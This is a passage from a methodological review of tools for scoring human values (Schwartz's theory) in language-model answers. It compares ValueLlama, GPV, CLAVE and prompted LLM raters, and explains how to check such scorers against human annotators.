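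Pellert and colleagues then combined the items into the 19 refined values and compared the correlations between values with those from people in 49 countries. Across all 171 pairs of values, the two sets correlated at 0.74, so the wording of the items accounts for 55% of the variation in how human values relate to each other. The map of the embeddings also formed a circle. After they rotated it to match the human map as closely as possible, the similarity was 0.88 on the first dimension, above the usual minimum of 0.85, and 0.82 on the second, below it. The average internal consistency of the 19 values was 0.77, compared with 0.70 for people.

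These figures come from the best of five embedding models, and the weakest matched the human map at only 0.53 and 0.26. The PVQ-RR is also freely available online, so a model may have memorised its items along with the theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models what they were looking for. It makes little difference to the question about GPV, because the circle appeared without a respondent who had any values, whether the model memorised it or inferred it from the meaning of the sentences.

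GPV uses ValueLlama instead of comparing embeddings, but ValueLlama started as a language model with the same kind of knowledge and was then trained on questionnaire items. Suppose three models each express ten opinions about the team question, and model A favours its own judgement in nine, model B in seven and model C in five. ValueLlama scores each opinion that favours the model's own judgement +0.9 for self-direction and −0.9 for conformity, and reverses the signs for opinions that favour the team's plan.

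| Model | Opinions for own judgement | Self-direction | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | +0.72 | −0.72 |
| B | 7 of 10 | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the GPV example, the scoring method makes the correlation between self-direction and conformity exactly −1, and it would be −1 even if the three models had picked their opinions at random. The PVQ measures the two values with separate items, so a person can rate both highly. If people who rate one highly tend to rate the other lower, that is evidence about how people's values are related.

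This scoring is defensible, because a human expert would also read a preference for one's own judgement over the team's plan as a point against conformity. Self-direction and conformity do conflict there, and a scorer that accounts for this conflict should make fewer random mistakes. This supports using ValueLlama to score texts, but it also means that GPV could not easily fail the test of producing a well-formed circle.

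Researchers could test how much of the circle comes from the scorer by pooling the perceptions from all 17 models, assigning them at random to 17 imaginary models and drawing the circle again. The imaginary models have no values of their own, so any circle that remains must come from ValueLlama and the mix of opinions in the pool. Researchers could also score self-direction on half of the answers and conformity on the other half. A negative correlation would then have to come from differences between models that appear in both halves.

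### A larger test with 693 subjects

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, the same group (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later applied GPV to many more subjects, combining 33 models with 21 system prompts to get 693. One prompt was neutral, 19 were instructions to pursue one of the refined Schwartz values, and the last was about animal welfare. They scored each subject on 123 specific values, such as empathy, punctuality and boldness, and tested whether the scores fitted the categories of Schwartz's theory.

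Schwartz's categories fitted the scores badly. The comparative fit index, which researchers usually want to be at least 0.90, was 0.23 for the ten Schwartz values and 0.56 for the four higher-order groups. The researchers also derived a new system of five values from half of the same data and tested it on the other half, where it reached 0.68, still below the usual standard. The poor fit of Schwartz's categories suggests that ValueLlama doesn't impose the whole of his theory on whatever it scores, particularly since most of the prompts came from that theory. But the researchers sorted the 123 values into Schwartz's categories by comparing embeddings, which may explain some of the poor fit.

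Part of Schwartz's structure still appeared. One of the five new values, risk-taking, correlated at about 0.6 with self-direction and stimulation, −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. This matches Schwartz's conflict between openness to change and conservation. It is unclear whether the pattern comes from the models, the prompts or ValueLlama, because ValueLlama produced both sets of scores in every correlation.

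The follow-up also compared GPV scores from two sets of prompts, one designed to draw out values and one designed to provoke harmful answers. Across 17 models, the correlation between a model's two profiles averaged 0.87. That is higher than the shifts between prompt sets described earlier might suggest, although models that share a common profile will show high correlations even if their individual differences are unstable. The first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was among the least safe models, was a clear exception at 0.19. The follow-up also used more subjects to build the value system and repeated the same test of safety prediction. Accuracy was 74% ± 16 for the ten Schwartz values, almost unchanged, and 81% ± 15 for the four groups.

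### What GPV offers a researcher

The best argument for GPV is practical. Ye and colleagues point out that it needs no cooperation from the person or model it measures, so a researcher can apply it to old blogs or to chatbot answers that users have already received. It scores whole statements instead of counting words, and it can measure values that no questionnaire covers. ValueLlama is small and freely available, though the researchers grant that a stronger general-purpose model with a good prompt might work as well.

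They acknowledge that they tested the method only in English, that the people who checked the extracted perceptions came from similar backgrounds, and that the blogs rarely touched on controversial subjects. Coverage can also be low on new material. ValueLlama returned only zeros for nearly half of the free answers that Chetvergov and colleagues collected, while another classifier given the same extracted perceptions found a value in 96.3% of them.

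## Using a general-purpose language model as the rater

Researchers who don't want to train a scorer like ValueLlama can ask a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, which values a text expresses. This kind of rater needs only a prompt, can read a long answer in full and can use any definitions the researcher supplies. It is also the scorer most likely to resemble the models it rates.

### Writing the rating prompt

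A usable prompt can be short:

> Below are a question and an answer. For each of the ten values defined here, decide whether the answer supports the value (+1), opposes it (−1) or does neither (0). Judge what the answer recommends, and ignore values it only mentions. Return only the ten numbers.

The definitions, the question and the answer follow. Suppose the answer is "Hand in your notice. Your parents will be upset for a while, but it's your life, and you have savings for six months." Small changes to the instruction can change the result, as in these invented but plausible outputs:

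| Instruction to the rater | Self-direction | Conformity | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports or opposes, with definitions | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Supports or opposes, value names only | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present or absent, with definitions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of expression from 0 to 6, with definitions | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Name the single main value | named | not named | not named |

When the rater is given only the names of the values, it does not mark conformity as present, because Schwartz's definition includes not upsetting other people, which is hard to guess from the word. It marks security as present because the answer mentions savings, although the advice doesn't depend much on safety.

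The evidence on including definitions in the prompt is mixed. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, developed their prompt on texts labelled for moral foundations. Adding definitions, worked examples, a request for reasoning or word lists did not improve it significantly. On a less familiar theory, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, the version with definitions did best in four of seven categories. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, argue that definitions from Schwartz's theory reduce spurious attributions. They also found that revising the prompt after studying its errors brought a model's labels closer to those of experts. A likely explanation is that models can already roughly identify a value such as "tradition" without a definition, so definitions help mainly where two values are easily confused.

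The wording of a definition can also make a value apply more broadly. The prompt in *Lessons Without Borders?*, adapted from MoVa, describes security as safety, harmony and stability in society, relationships and the self, and gives "belonging" as an example. A rater could reasonably apply that definition to any story in which a family makes up after a quarrel.

A researcher can ask the rater about the values one at a time or all together. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, Chen and colleagues got better results by asking about all five moral foundations in one prompt. On Reddit comments, F1 for authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43. To find out why, they returned to separate prompts but gave the rater the labels for the other four foundations. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rater seems to use each label as context for the others. The single prompt is also cheaper. But a rater that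 scores all ten Schwartz values together can balance them against each other, so correlations between the scores may come from the rater. The same problem makes GPV's value circle hard to interpret.

Allowing several labels per text leads the rater to assign more secondary values. When Chen and colleagues ran their prompt on the 40 PVQ-40 items, the rater always assigned the intended value, but it added one or two others to 17 of the items. For example, it assigned stimulation as well as self-direction to an item about being curious and interested in things. Chen and colleagues treat the extra values as a weakness of the questionnaire, but they could equally mean that the rater assigns too many values.

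A numerical scale records differences of degree that a yes-or-no answer would miss, but raters use scales differently. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared model and human ratings of mental health responses. For the quality of guidance, people gave an average rating of about 3.7, Claude 4.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.2 and GPT-4o 4.4. When rating empathy, GPT-4o put the responses in nearly the same order as people did, but its scores were at a different level. Its consistency with the human ratings was 0.84 on a measure that ignores a constant shift and 0.29 on one that penalises it.

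A rater that compares responses in pairs does not have to score how strongly each one expresses a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* includes a prompt for judging which of two responses expresses a given value more, with "tie" as an option. Raters may favour a response because of its position, so researchers should run each pair in both orders.

### What repeated ratings can fix

Researchers often have the model rate each text several times and keep the majority label. Milkova and Rudnev (2026) did this in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge three times whether each post from VKontakte, a Russian social network, expressed any value. The three runs agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.53 among three experts and 0.44 among crowd workers.

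The model was consistent but no more accurate than the crowd workers. Its majority label and theirs both had an F1 of 0.65 against the experts' majority label. The model's precision was 0.56, so the experts rejected 44% of the posts it flagged. It often mistook advertising and stock inspirational messages for expressions of value. Because runs of the same model repeat the same misreadings, a high kappa between them is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

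Repetition is more informative when something changes between runs, such as the order of the values or the wording of the instructions. The share of votes can also be worth keeping. If the model finds security in two of three runs, a researcher can record 0.67 instead of rounding up to 1. Milkova and Rudnev combined repeated GPT-4 judgements into such "soft labels" and used them to train a smaller classifier.

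### CLAVE and the adaptation of a rater

Instructions may not fully override a prompted model's own interpretation of a value. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024), an early attempt to solve this problem, divides the work between two models. A large model reads the text, and a small model trained on human labels makes the judgement.

The large model first restates the answer as general "value concepts", leaving out the details of the situation. From the answer about resigning, it might extract "putting one's own choice above family approval". A program then compares this concept with a pool that the large model extracted earlier from human-labelled examples. If a concept in the pool is similar enough, it replaces the new one. The small model receives the definition of a value and the concepts, but not the original text, and decides whether the concepts support the value, oppose it or are unrelated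 to it. The small model only has to learn how people label a limited set of concepts, while the large model deals with the variety of ordinary language.

Yao and colleagues tested this on three sets of labelled answers. One resembled the training data, another contained reworded versions of those texts, some with changes that reversed the label, and the last came from a different collection. These are some of the results for Schwartz values:

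| Rater | Accuracy on similar texts | Accuracy on reworded texts | Accuracy on the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with a plain prompt | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B trained directly on the texts | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| CLAVE with Mistral-7B | 75% | 75% | 82% |
| CLAVE with Llama 2 | 70% | 82% | 84% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 69% | 89% |

The plain prompt did badly on the similar texts, but so did the crowd workers. Those texts come from Value FULCRA, which has its own labelling conventions, notably for achievement. A model can learn such conventions from examples more easily than a person can guess them. The result therefore favours training when a researcher wants to reproduce a particular set of labels, but it is weaker evidence of which rater identifies values better.

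CLAVE did better than direct training on the other two sets. Its training set had 2,463 examples, or about 246 per value, and its advantage over a directly trained Llama 2 was larger when both were trained on fewer examples. ChatGPT was much worse than GPT-4 at judging values itself but still worked well as CLAVE's large model, because extracting a concept is easier than applying Schwartz's categories.

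*Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) adopted CLAVE to score the open-ended answers of language models, on the grounds that large commercial models lean towards common values and small trained ones are easily misled by new phrasing. But Chen and colleagues, whose team included all three of CLAVE's authors, reported 87% accuracy on the new collection with an all-at-once prompt and no training. Directly trained models and CLAVE still did better on the similar texts. Researchers can also train the large model itself. *Whose Values?* had GPT-4o rate social media posts on all 19 refined values from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's average rank correlation with individual readers rose from 0.165 to 0.294 after training on 600 posts that readers had largely agreed on.

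With today's models, a plain prompt seems a reasonable starting point. Training the rater is worth the effort when the researcher has labels it must reproduce.

### Which values raters mistake for each other

A rater has to recognise a value before it can judge support for it. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, published in July 2026 by the team behind *STONIC*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The prompt listed the value names without definitions and asked each model to rank the three values the text expressed most clearly.

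The researchers began with 70,649 texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics or messages marked as inappropriate in an earlier dataset. ValueLlama labelled the texts, and GPT-4.1-mini independently labelled 43,165 of them. The two models chose the same value for only 14,516, about a third. From these, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, limiting how many could come from one source. Twelve people then labelled the selected texts, with two people labelling each one. At least one of the two agreed with the models' label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

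Of 21 models, 20 gave usable output often enough for the researchers to analyse their errors. The models' first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and the correct value was among their three choices 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B had the highest first-choice accuracy at 85.9%, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 80.6%. These are fairly small models, and a frontier model might score higher. But the texts were only those on which two models had agreed, so they are clearer than most texts a rater sees in practice.

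About half of the errors (50.9%) went to a neighbouring value on the circle. The researchers calculated that 24.4% would do so if each model made the same number of errors and used the same wrong labels at random. The most common confusions mostly ran in one direction:

| Value in the text | Mistaken for | Share of that value's texts | Share for the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
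| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The researchers examined 62 texts that at least half of the models had misread in the same way. In many, the models read a demand on behalf of everyone as kindness to particular people, and so mistook universalism for benevolence. In others, they focused on the safety a rule produces instead of the rule itself, or read an inherited custom as obedience. They also sometimes mistook security for power by reading protection as domination.

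One-way mistakes distort a value profile because they don't cancel out. The raters recognised 47.5% of the texts about universalism and labelled 29.5% of them as benevolence. They recognised 81.8% of the benevolence texts and labelled only 2.9% as universalism. If a model's answers contained 100 texts about each of these two values and no others, an average rater would report about 50 on universalism and 111 on benevolence. The model would appear to care twice as much about people close to it as about people in general. Across the whole test, the predicted profile overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Combining the ten values into four groups removed fewer than half of the errors, because the rest crossed a group boundary.

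How often one value is mistaken for another depends heavily on the rater. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. A researcher who changes raters mid-project could therefore measure a change in values even though the rated models' values have stayed the same.

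All of these results come from Russian texts and a prompt that gave only the names of the values. Definitions that state who benefits might reduce the confusion between universalism and benevolence, but the study did not test them.

### Two raters of the same story morals

*Lessons Without Borders?* shows how much the choice of rater affects a comparison between people and models. People from 14 language groups wrote 588 morals for 14 stories, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 392 more. Both models then acted as raters. They marked each of the ten values as present or absent in every moral, using the same prompt with definitions. (The main text names GPT-4o as one of the raters, while the appendix mentions o4-mini.)

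| Measure | Morals by people | Morals by models |
|---|---|---|
| No Schwartz value, GPT-4o as rater | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| No Schwartz value, Gemini as rater | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Values per moral, GPT-4o as rater | 0.83 | 1.48 |
| Values per moral, Gemini as rater | 2.41 | 2.86 |

The last two rows follow from the published percentages for each value. (The 0.1% is puzzling, because a single moral out of 392 would be 0.3%.)

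The measured share of texts that express a value depends on the rater. GPT-4o rates more than a third of the human morals as expressing none of Schwartz's values, while Gemini rates fewer than one in 20 that way. The share of human morals rated as expressing security is 17.3% with one rater and 65.1% with the other. A researcher who had GPT-4o rate the models' morals and Gemini rate the human ones would conclude that people write about values more than models do, but using either rater for both sets gives the opposite result.

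The two raters gave the same answer for 85.3% of the labels. Because most values are absent from most morals, two raters who gave their yes answers at random, each at its own rate, would agree on about 69%. In nearly all of the disagreements, judging by the percentages, Gemini found a value that GPT-4o did not. The raters agreed more closely on the ranking of the values (Spearman's rho of 0.87). The researchers suggest that the two models interpret the values similarly but have different thresholds for a yes answer, which fits these numbers.

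The gap between people and models persists with either rater, and so does the pattern described earlier, in which models' morals favour widely shared values over rarer ones such as power. The size of the gap is less certain, since models' morals contain 78% more values than human ones with GPT-4o as rater but only 19% more with Gemini. For some values, the choice of rater also changes whether people or models express them more often. With GPT-4o as rater, achievement appears in 3.6% of human morals and 2.0% of GPT-4o's, but with Gemini as rater it appears in 14.3% and 17.3%.

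The gap could have causes other than a difference in values. For a Korean story, one person wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote that selfless love and willingness to sacrifice matter more than survival. The short human moral gives a rater little to label because, unlike GPT-4o's, it doesn't name its principles. The researchers also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This was a sensible precaution against participants who used chatbots, but it may have removed some human morals that stated values the way models do. When the researchers repeated their comparisons of meaning with the discarded morals included, they got the same pattern, but they do not report doing this for the value labels.

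### When the rater resembles the model it rates

Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them to give answers that people approve of. A model used as a rater may therefore detect a value more readily when a text expresses it the way the rater would. If so, models' texts would score higher than human texts with the same content, and a second rater with similar training would agree with the inflated scores.

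The story-morals study is compatible with this but doesn't establish it. Both raters had also written some of the morals. GPT-4o marked an average of 1.74 values per moral in its own work and 1.22 in Gemini's. Gemini marked 2.91 in GPT-4o's morals and 2.82 in its own, so the raters didn't both give their own morals the higher count. GPT-4o's morals had the higher count with both raters, but the gap was much larger in GPT-4o's ratings. That difference could reflect a preference for a familiar style, or it may have arisen because Gemini marked values as present so often that there was little room for the counts to differ. Neither comparison shows whether both raters favour model-written text in general.

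In the recognition study, Gemma agreed with the reference labels 85.9% of the time, while the individual human annotators agreed with them 78.1% of the time. Gemma may have made fewer careless mistakes than tired annotators. But two other language models had chosen the labels, and a third model may reproduce their choices more easily than a person can.

Using raters from several developers reduces errors that differ between raters, such as the opposite confusions of SOLAR and Granite. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right 70% of the time. Eight confusions in the recognition study, including the one between universalism and benevolence, recurred across models, so a vote would tend to preserve them. The error patterns of models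 from the same family were hardly more alike than those of models from different families (average similarity 0.634 and 0.621), so testing each rater on labelled examples is a better way to choose a panel than counting developers. The panel should also include at least one rater that wrote none of the texts. Researchers should publish each rater's profile alongside the average, which hides differences as large as those between GPT-4o and Gemini.

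The author's name is easy to hide. The prompt in *Lessons Without Borders?* showed the rater only the text of the moral, and the gap still appeared. A rater that can't see the name can still respond to polish and explicit statements of principle. To test for this, researchers could have a model rewrite the human texts in a smoother style without changing what they recommend, then rate both versions. If the smoother versions score higher, the rater is responding to style.

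Human checks are the only remedy that doesn't rely on another language model, and they work best when they target known errors. In their VKontakte study, Milkova and Rudnev kept ChatGPT's label unless all the crowd workers agreed that a post expressed no value, because ChatGPT's typical mistake was assigning values that a post didn't express. They judged the combined labels more accurate than those from either source alone. In a later paper, they first looked for recurring errors and then sent experts the kinds of text that caused them.

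Polished writing can sway people too. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, readers from the same 14 language groups chose which of two morals suited a story better, and they preferred GPT-4o's morals to the human ones in every comparison. Human checkers should therefore say which values a text expresses, without seeing the model's labels or judging how good the text is.

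## Checking a scorer against human readers

After choosing a scorer, a researcher still has to check whether its scores match people's judgments of the answers in the study. The researcher usually draws a sample of those answers, has at least three people label them, measures how well the people agree, compares the scorer's output with their majority label, and sets any cut-off on prompts not used in the final test.

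### Choosing the answers and the readers

As with trained classifiers, the sample must come from the answers to be scored and include enough examples of the rare values. A researcher can draw equal numbers of answers from each group the scorer has labelled, which avoids having to label thousands of random answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of people working with chatbots, checked a classifier of user messages this way. It sampled 100 of 3,171 messages, balanced across three tasks and the classifier's two labels, so that easy agreement on one common label could not inflate the result.

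Recall measured on a balanced sample needs to be reweighted to match the full set of answers. Suppose a scorer flags hedonism in 50 of 1,000 answers. People read all 50, plus 50 of the 950 unflagged answers, and find hedonism in 40 of the first group and two of the second. Each unflagged answer in the sample represents 19 in the full set, so the two missed cases represent about 38, and the scorer's recall is about 40/78, or 51%. Without reweighting, it would appear to be 40/42, or 95%.

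The readers need definitions and practice. In *Whose Values?*, people first labelled four invented posts and saw the correct answer whenever they made a mistake. They then took a test on four more posts, and those who got fewer than two right could not continue.

If readers use a numerical scale, the form should also let them record that a text contains no evidence about a value. *Value Faces* (2026) has its model-based raters give a score from 1 to 5 or a separate code for "no data", so that a value absent from the text is not counted as rejected.

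Readers should also label the texts independently of one another. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery by language models, pairs of annotators agreed on 91% to 97% of items after discussing their labels. According to the paper, such figures do not measure independent reliability.

Three readers are enough for a majority label, but ambiguous texts may need more. In *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024) estimated from a pilot that they needed about 25 ratings per song for reliable averages. Even with that many, the raters did not score any value consistently for 62 of the 360 songs. Advice from a chatbot is usually plainer than a song lyric, so it probably needs fewer readers.

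### How far people agree

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often several people agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For their check of *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues had three people label 200 free answers for each of the ten values. On whether a value was present, pairs of annotators agreed 73.8% of the time. The reported kappa is 0.415, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%:

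(0.738 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.415

A chance agreement of 55% implies the annotators marked a value as present in about 34% of cases, or 3.4 values per answer.

The annotators agreed more on direction. When two of them both saw a value, the published figures imply that they chose the same label (supported, opposed, or mentioned without a clear direction) about 90% of the time, though chance alone would give about 79% because nearly all of these labels must have been "supported".

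Kappa can be misleading for rare values. Suppose two readers each spot 80% of the answers that express a value and wrongly mark 5% of the others, with unrelated errors. If half of the answers express the value, their kappa is 0.58. If 2% do, it is 0.18, although the readers are no worse. *Not What, But How* (2026), which audits the style of chatbot answers, avoids kappa for this reason and reports positive agreement:

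positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + only one yes)

In the example, positive agreement also falls, from 0.76 to 0.23, so it does not remove the problem. But it is easy to interpret. A value of 0.23 means that when one reader finds hedonism, the other usually does not. A researcher can then collect more examples before trusting any score for that value.

Human readers tend to agree only moderately, at best, on Schwartz values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, the two people who labelled each text chose the same main value 62.4% of the time (kappa 0.58), although the texts were unusually clear. Agreement was much lower in *Whose Values?*, where a median of six raters scored each post on the 19 refined values and the average rank correlation between two raters was 0.20. The researchers point out that this measure is harsh, because most scores are zero and a small change can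 reorder the rest. They also argue that some of the disagreement is real, since people can read the same post differently without either being wrong.

### Comparing the scorer with the readers

A scorer that outputs a number can be judged by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where readers found a value than to one where they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1. A researcher can compute AUROC without choosing a cut-off, but needs one to count how many answers express a value.

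If researchers choose the cut-off that works best on the labelled answers and then report accuracy on the same answers, they overstate the scorer's accuracy. The test answers should also come from different prompts than the answers used to choose the cut-off, because models often respond to the same dilemma in similar ways. Chetvergov and colleagues chose the cut-off for one classifier on three of their four sets of prompts, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this with each set as the test set.

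The result should be compared with how well people agree with each other, measured in a comparable way. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agree more closely with the majority of three coders than with the coders individually, because a majority vote cancels some individual errors. Comparing a model's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two people therefore favours the model. A fairer method compares each person with the majority of the others. *Whose Values?* found that the correlation between raters rose from 0.20 to 0.26 when each rater was compared with the average of the others. The untrained GPT-4o's 0.165, reported earlier, is below both figures.

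Formal tests check whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) measures whether a panel of people and a model agrees about as well as an all-human panel. It often needs only about 100 labelled items, and different people can label different items. But a model can pass this test even when the people barely agree with each other, in which case the labels may contain little information. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model and the people share.

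Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their rater, GPT-4o-mini, against 51 people, who each rated six values in each of ten answers on a scale from 1 to 6. The 3,060 pairs of ratings correlated at 0.48. This is higher than GPT-4o's 0.165 in *Whose Values?*, but the task was easier. For each answer, a language model had picked three values because they were relevant and three because they were not, so much of the correlation could come from telling relevant values from irrelevant ones.

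### Five scorers read the same answers

The 200 labelled answers are part of a much larger experiment. Chetvergov and colleagues published *STONIC* in August 2026 to test whether a model's ratings, choices and free answers reveal the same values. They used 35 configurations of open-weight models, of which 20 were tuned to follow instructions and 15 were base models, which are trained only to continue text. Each configuration faced the same 5,144 situations in three ways:

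- It rated ready-made responses one at a time, using the PVQ's six answers.
- It chose between pairs of these responses, seeing each pair in both orders because the order can affect the choice.
- It wrote a short answer of its own, without seeing the responses.

The ratings and choices can be compared directly, but the free answers need a scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five scoring pipelines on these answers. Two begin with GPV's extraction step, and the other three score the text itself.

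| Pipeline | Measures | Answers with a nonzero profile | Answers with several active values | Active values per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPV extraction, then ValueLlama | support or opposition | 53.1% | 26.4% | 0.97 |
| GPV extraction, then DeBERTa | presence | 96.3% | 0.3% | 0.24 |
| DeBERTa on each sentence | presence | 97.1% | 1.1% | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa on the whole answer | presence | 97.1% | 12.6% | 0.78 |
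| Model trained on Value FULCRA | support or opposition | 97.1% | 95.7% | 3.50 |

The third column is a weak measure of quality. One of the 35 configurations returned almost no text, so 97.1% covers practically every non-empty answer, and DeBERTa's probabilities are hardly ever exactly zero.

The pipelines also differ in which values they assign to the answers. DeBERTa gave the same top value for 82% of answers whether it scored them whole or sentence by sentence, but ValueLlama and sentence-level DeBERTa gave the same top value for only 31%. Universalism ranked first overall when DeBERTa scored the extracted opinions and next to last when ValueLlama scored them.

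The researchers examined 40 answers more closely and found several recurring causes of disagreement. DeBERTa often classified a statement about environmental responsibility as universalism where ValueLlama gave no score. A warning about arrest could count as conformity in the original text but as security after the extractor reworded it. Some of the disagreement was legitimate, because presence and support are different measures.

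The human labels give a way to choose between the pipelines, at least for presence. Chetvergov and colleagues compared three of them with the majority label:

| Pipeline | Answers compared | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Value FULCRA | 91 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| GPV extraction, then DeBERTa | 200 | 0.784 | 0.629 |
| GPV extraction, then ValueLlama | 200 | 0.585 | 0.329 |

The FULCRA model ranks first, but the comparison is uneven. It scored only 91 of the 200 answers, and those may have been easier. The cut-offs behind the F1 scores were also set differently, with DeBERTa's taken from the other sets of prompts and the other two pipelines using a fixed one. Scoring the same 91 answers with all three would settle the ranking.

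Chetvergov and colleagues call the FULCRA model "nearly saturated" because it finds several values in almost every answer, and they do not use it as their main scorer. But its count is close to that of the human annotators, who marked about 3.4 active values per answer. FULCRA finds 3.5, while the other pipelines find fewer than one. A researcher could reasonably use FULCRA to measure whether values are present, but not to identify an answer's main value, because the median gap between its two highest scores is 0.00024.

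ValueLlama did only slightly better than guessing. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute this partly to its being trained to judge relevance and direction, not to detect every value in a text. This is fair, but ValueLlama also produced the profiles described earlier, so their result that universalism is rare in free answers now looks doubtful. The check did not compare any scorer's judgement of direction with the human labels, so it does not show how well ValueLlama does its intended task.

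The labelled answers were also cleaner than most, so the scorers would probably do worse on the full collection. The labelled answers came from nine instruction-tuned configurations, 50 from each set of prompts, and the researchers had removed answers that were repetitive or copied the prompt.

### Why similar rankings do not validate the labels

Chetvergov and colleagues also ranked 17 configurations by how consistent their values were across the three tasks, once with each of the five pipelines. The pipelines disagreed about individual answers, but the four alternative rankings had correlations of 0.966 to 0.988 with the main one.

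The formula explains much of this. In simplified form, a configuration's score is

score = 100 × √(agreement × coverage × (1 + similarity) / 2)

Agreement is how often a model's choices match its ratings, and it does not involve a scorer. Coverage is the share of situations with usable profiles, which was similar across the pipelines. Only similarity, the resemblance between a model's value profiles in different tasks, depends on how the scorer labels the text. Take three invented models:

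| Model | Agreement | Coverage | Score if similarity is 0 | Score if similarity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.9 | 60 | 73 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 46 | 56 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.3 | 27 | 34 |

The order is X, Y, Z for any scorer's similarity between 0 and 0.5. Two scorers could differ on every text and still produce identical rankings.

Rankings can also match when the formula has no shared part. If a scorer mistakes half of all universalism for benevolence in every model's answers, it halves each model's universalism score. The models stay in the same order on universalism, even though every profile is wrong. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that agreement between averages cannot replace agreement on individual texts.

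A scorer's internal consistency is a poor substitute for human labels. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested hundreds of combinations of model and prompt. Their median internal consistency (alpha) was 0.91, but alpha had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well a combination identified depression. Agreement between reworded versions of the prompt correlated with accuracy at 0.71. If the same holds for values, checking this agreement could help a researcher choose between prompts before paying anyone to label texts, though it would not show how accurate the chosen prompt is.

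### Models compared with expert analysts

Trained experts also disagree about values, especially in long texts. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently identified the main values in each interview, and the majority view determined its top three of the ten Schwartz values. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic related to kappa) of 0.389.

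Four open-weight models then read the translated transcripts and ranked the values. Each model did this under eight conditions, using each of four prompts with either the whole interview or shorter segments. The researchers calculated a human benchmark by comparing each expert with the combined judgement of the others.

| Reader | Overlap with the top three (F1) | Overlap weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|
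| Experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8 billion | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Because both lists contain three values, an F1 of 56.6 means Qwen3 got about 1.7 of the three right on average, compared with 1.75 for an expert. Picking three values at random would get 0.9 right, an F1 of 30, so the useful range starts at about 30, not 0. Qwen3 identified the values nearly as well as the experts but was clearly worse at ranking them. Combining three models raised F1 by 8 to 10 points over the average single model. With only 12 interviews, small differences between readers mean little.

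All four models assigned security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may be detecting something the experts overlooked, or that training may have biased the models. Telling the models in one prompt that there are no good or bad values did not clearly improve accuracy.

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, models often mistook conformity for security and seldom did the reverse, which makes bias the more likely explanation. Before accepting a study's finding that language models care most about security, a researcher should check how often human readers find security in the same answers. A large difference from the scorer's rate would mean that the scorer's errors account for part of the result.

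### What a text expresses and what its author values

Even unanimous readers can judge only the values a text expresses, which may not be the writer's own. Demetriou and colleagues told their raters that a songwriter may write in someone else's voice, and asked them to rate the values of the speaker in the lyrics. A song that celebrates wealth can score high on power without revealing anything about its writer. Language models also write in other voices, for example when a system prompt assigns them a role or when they adapt their advice to what a user seems to want.

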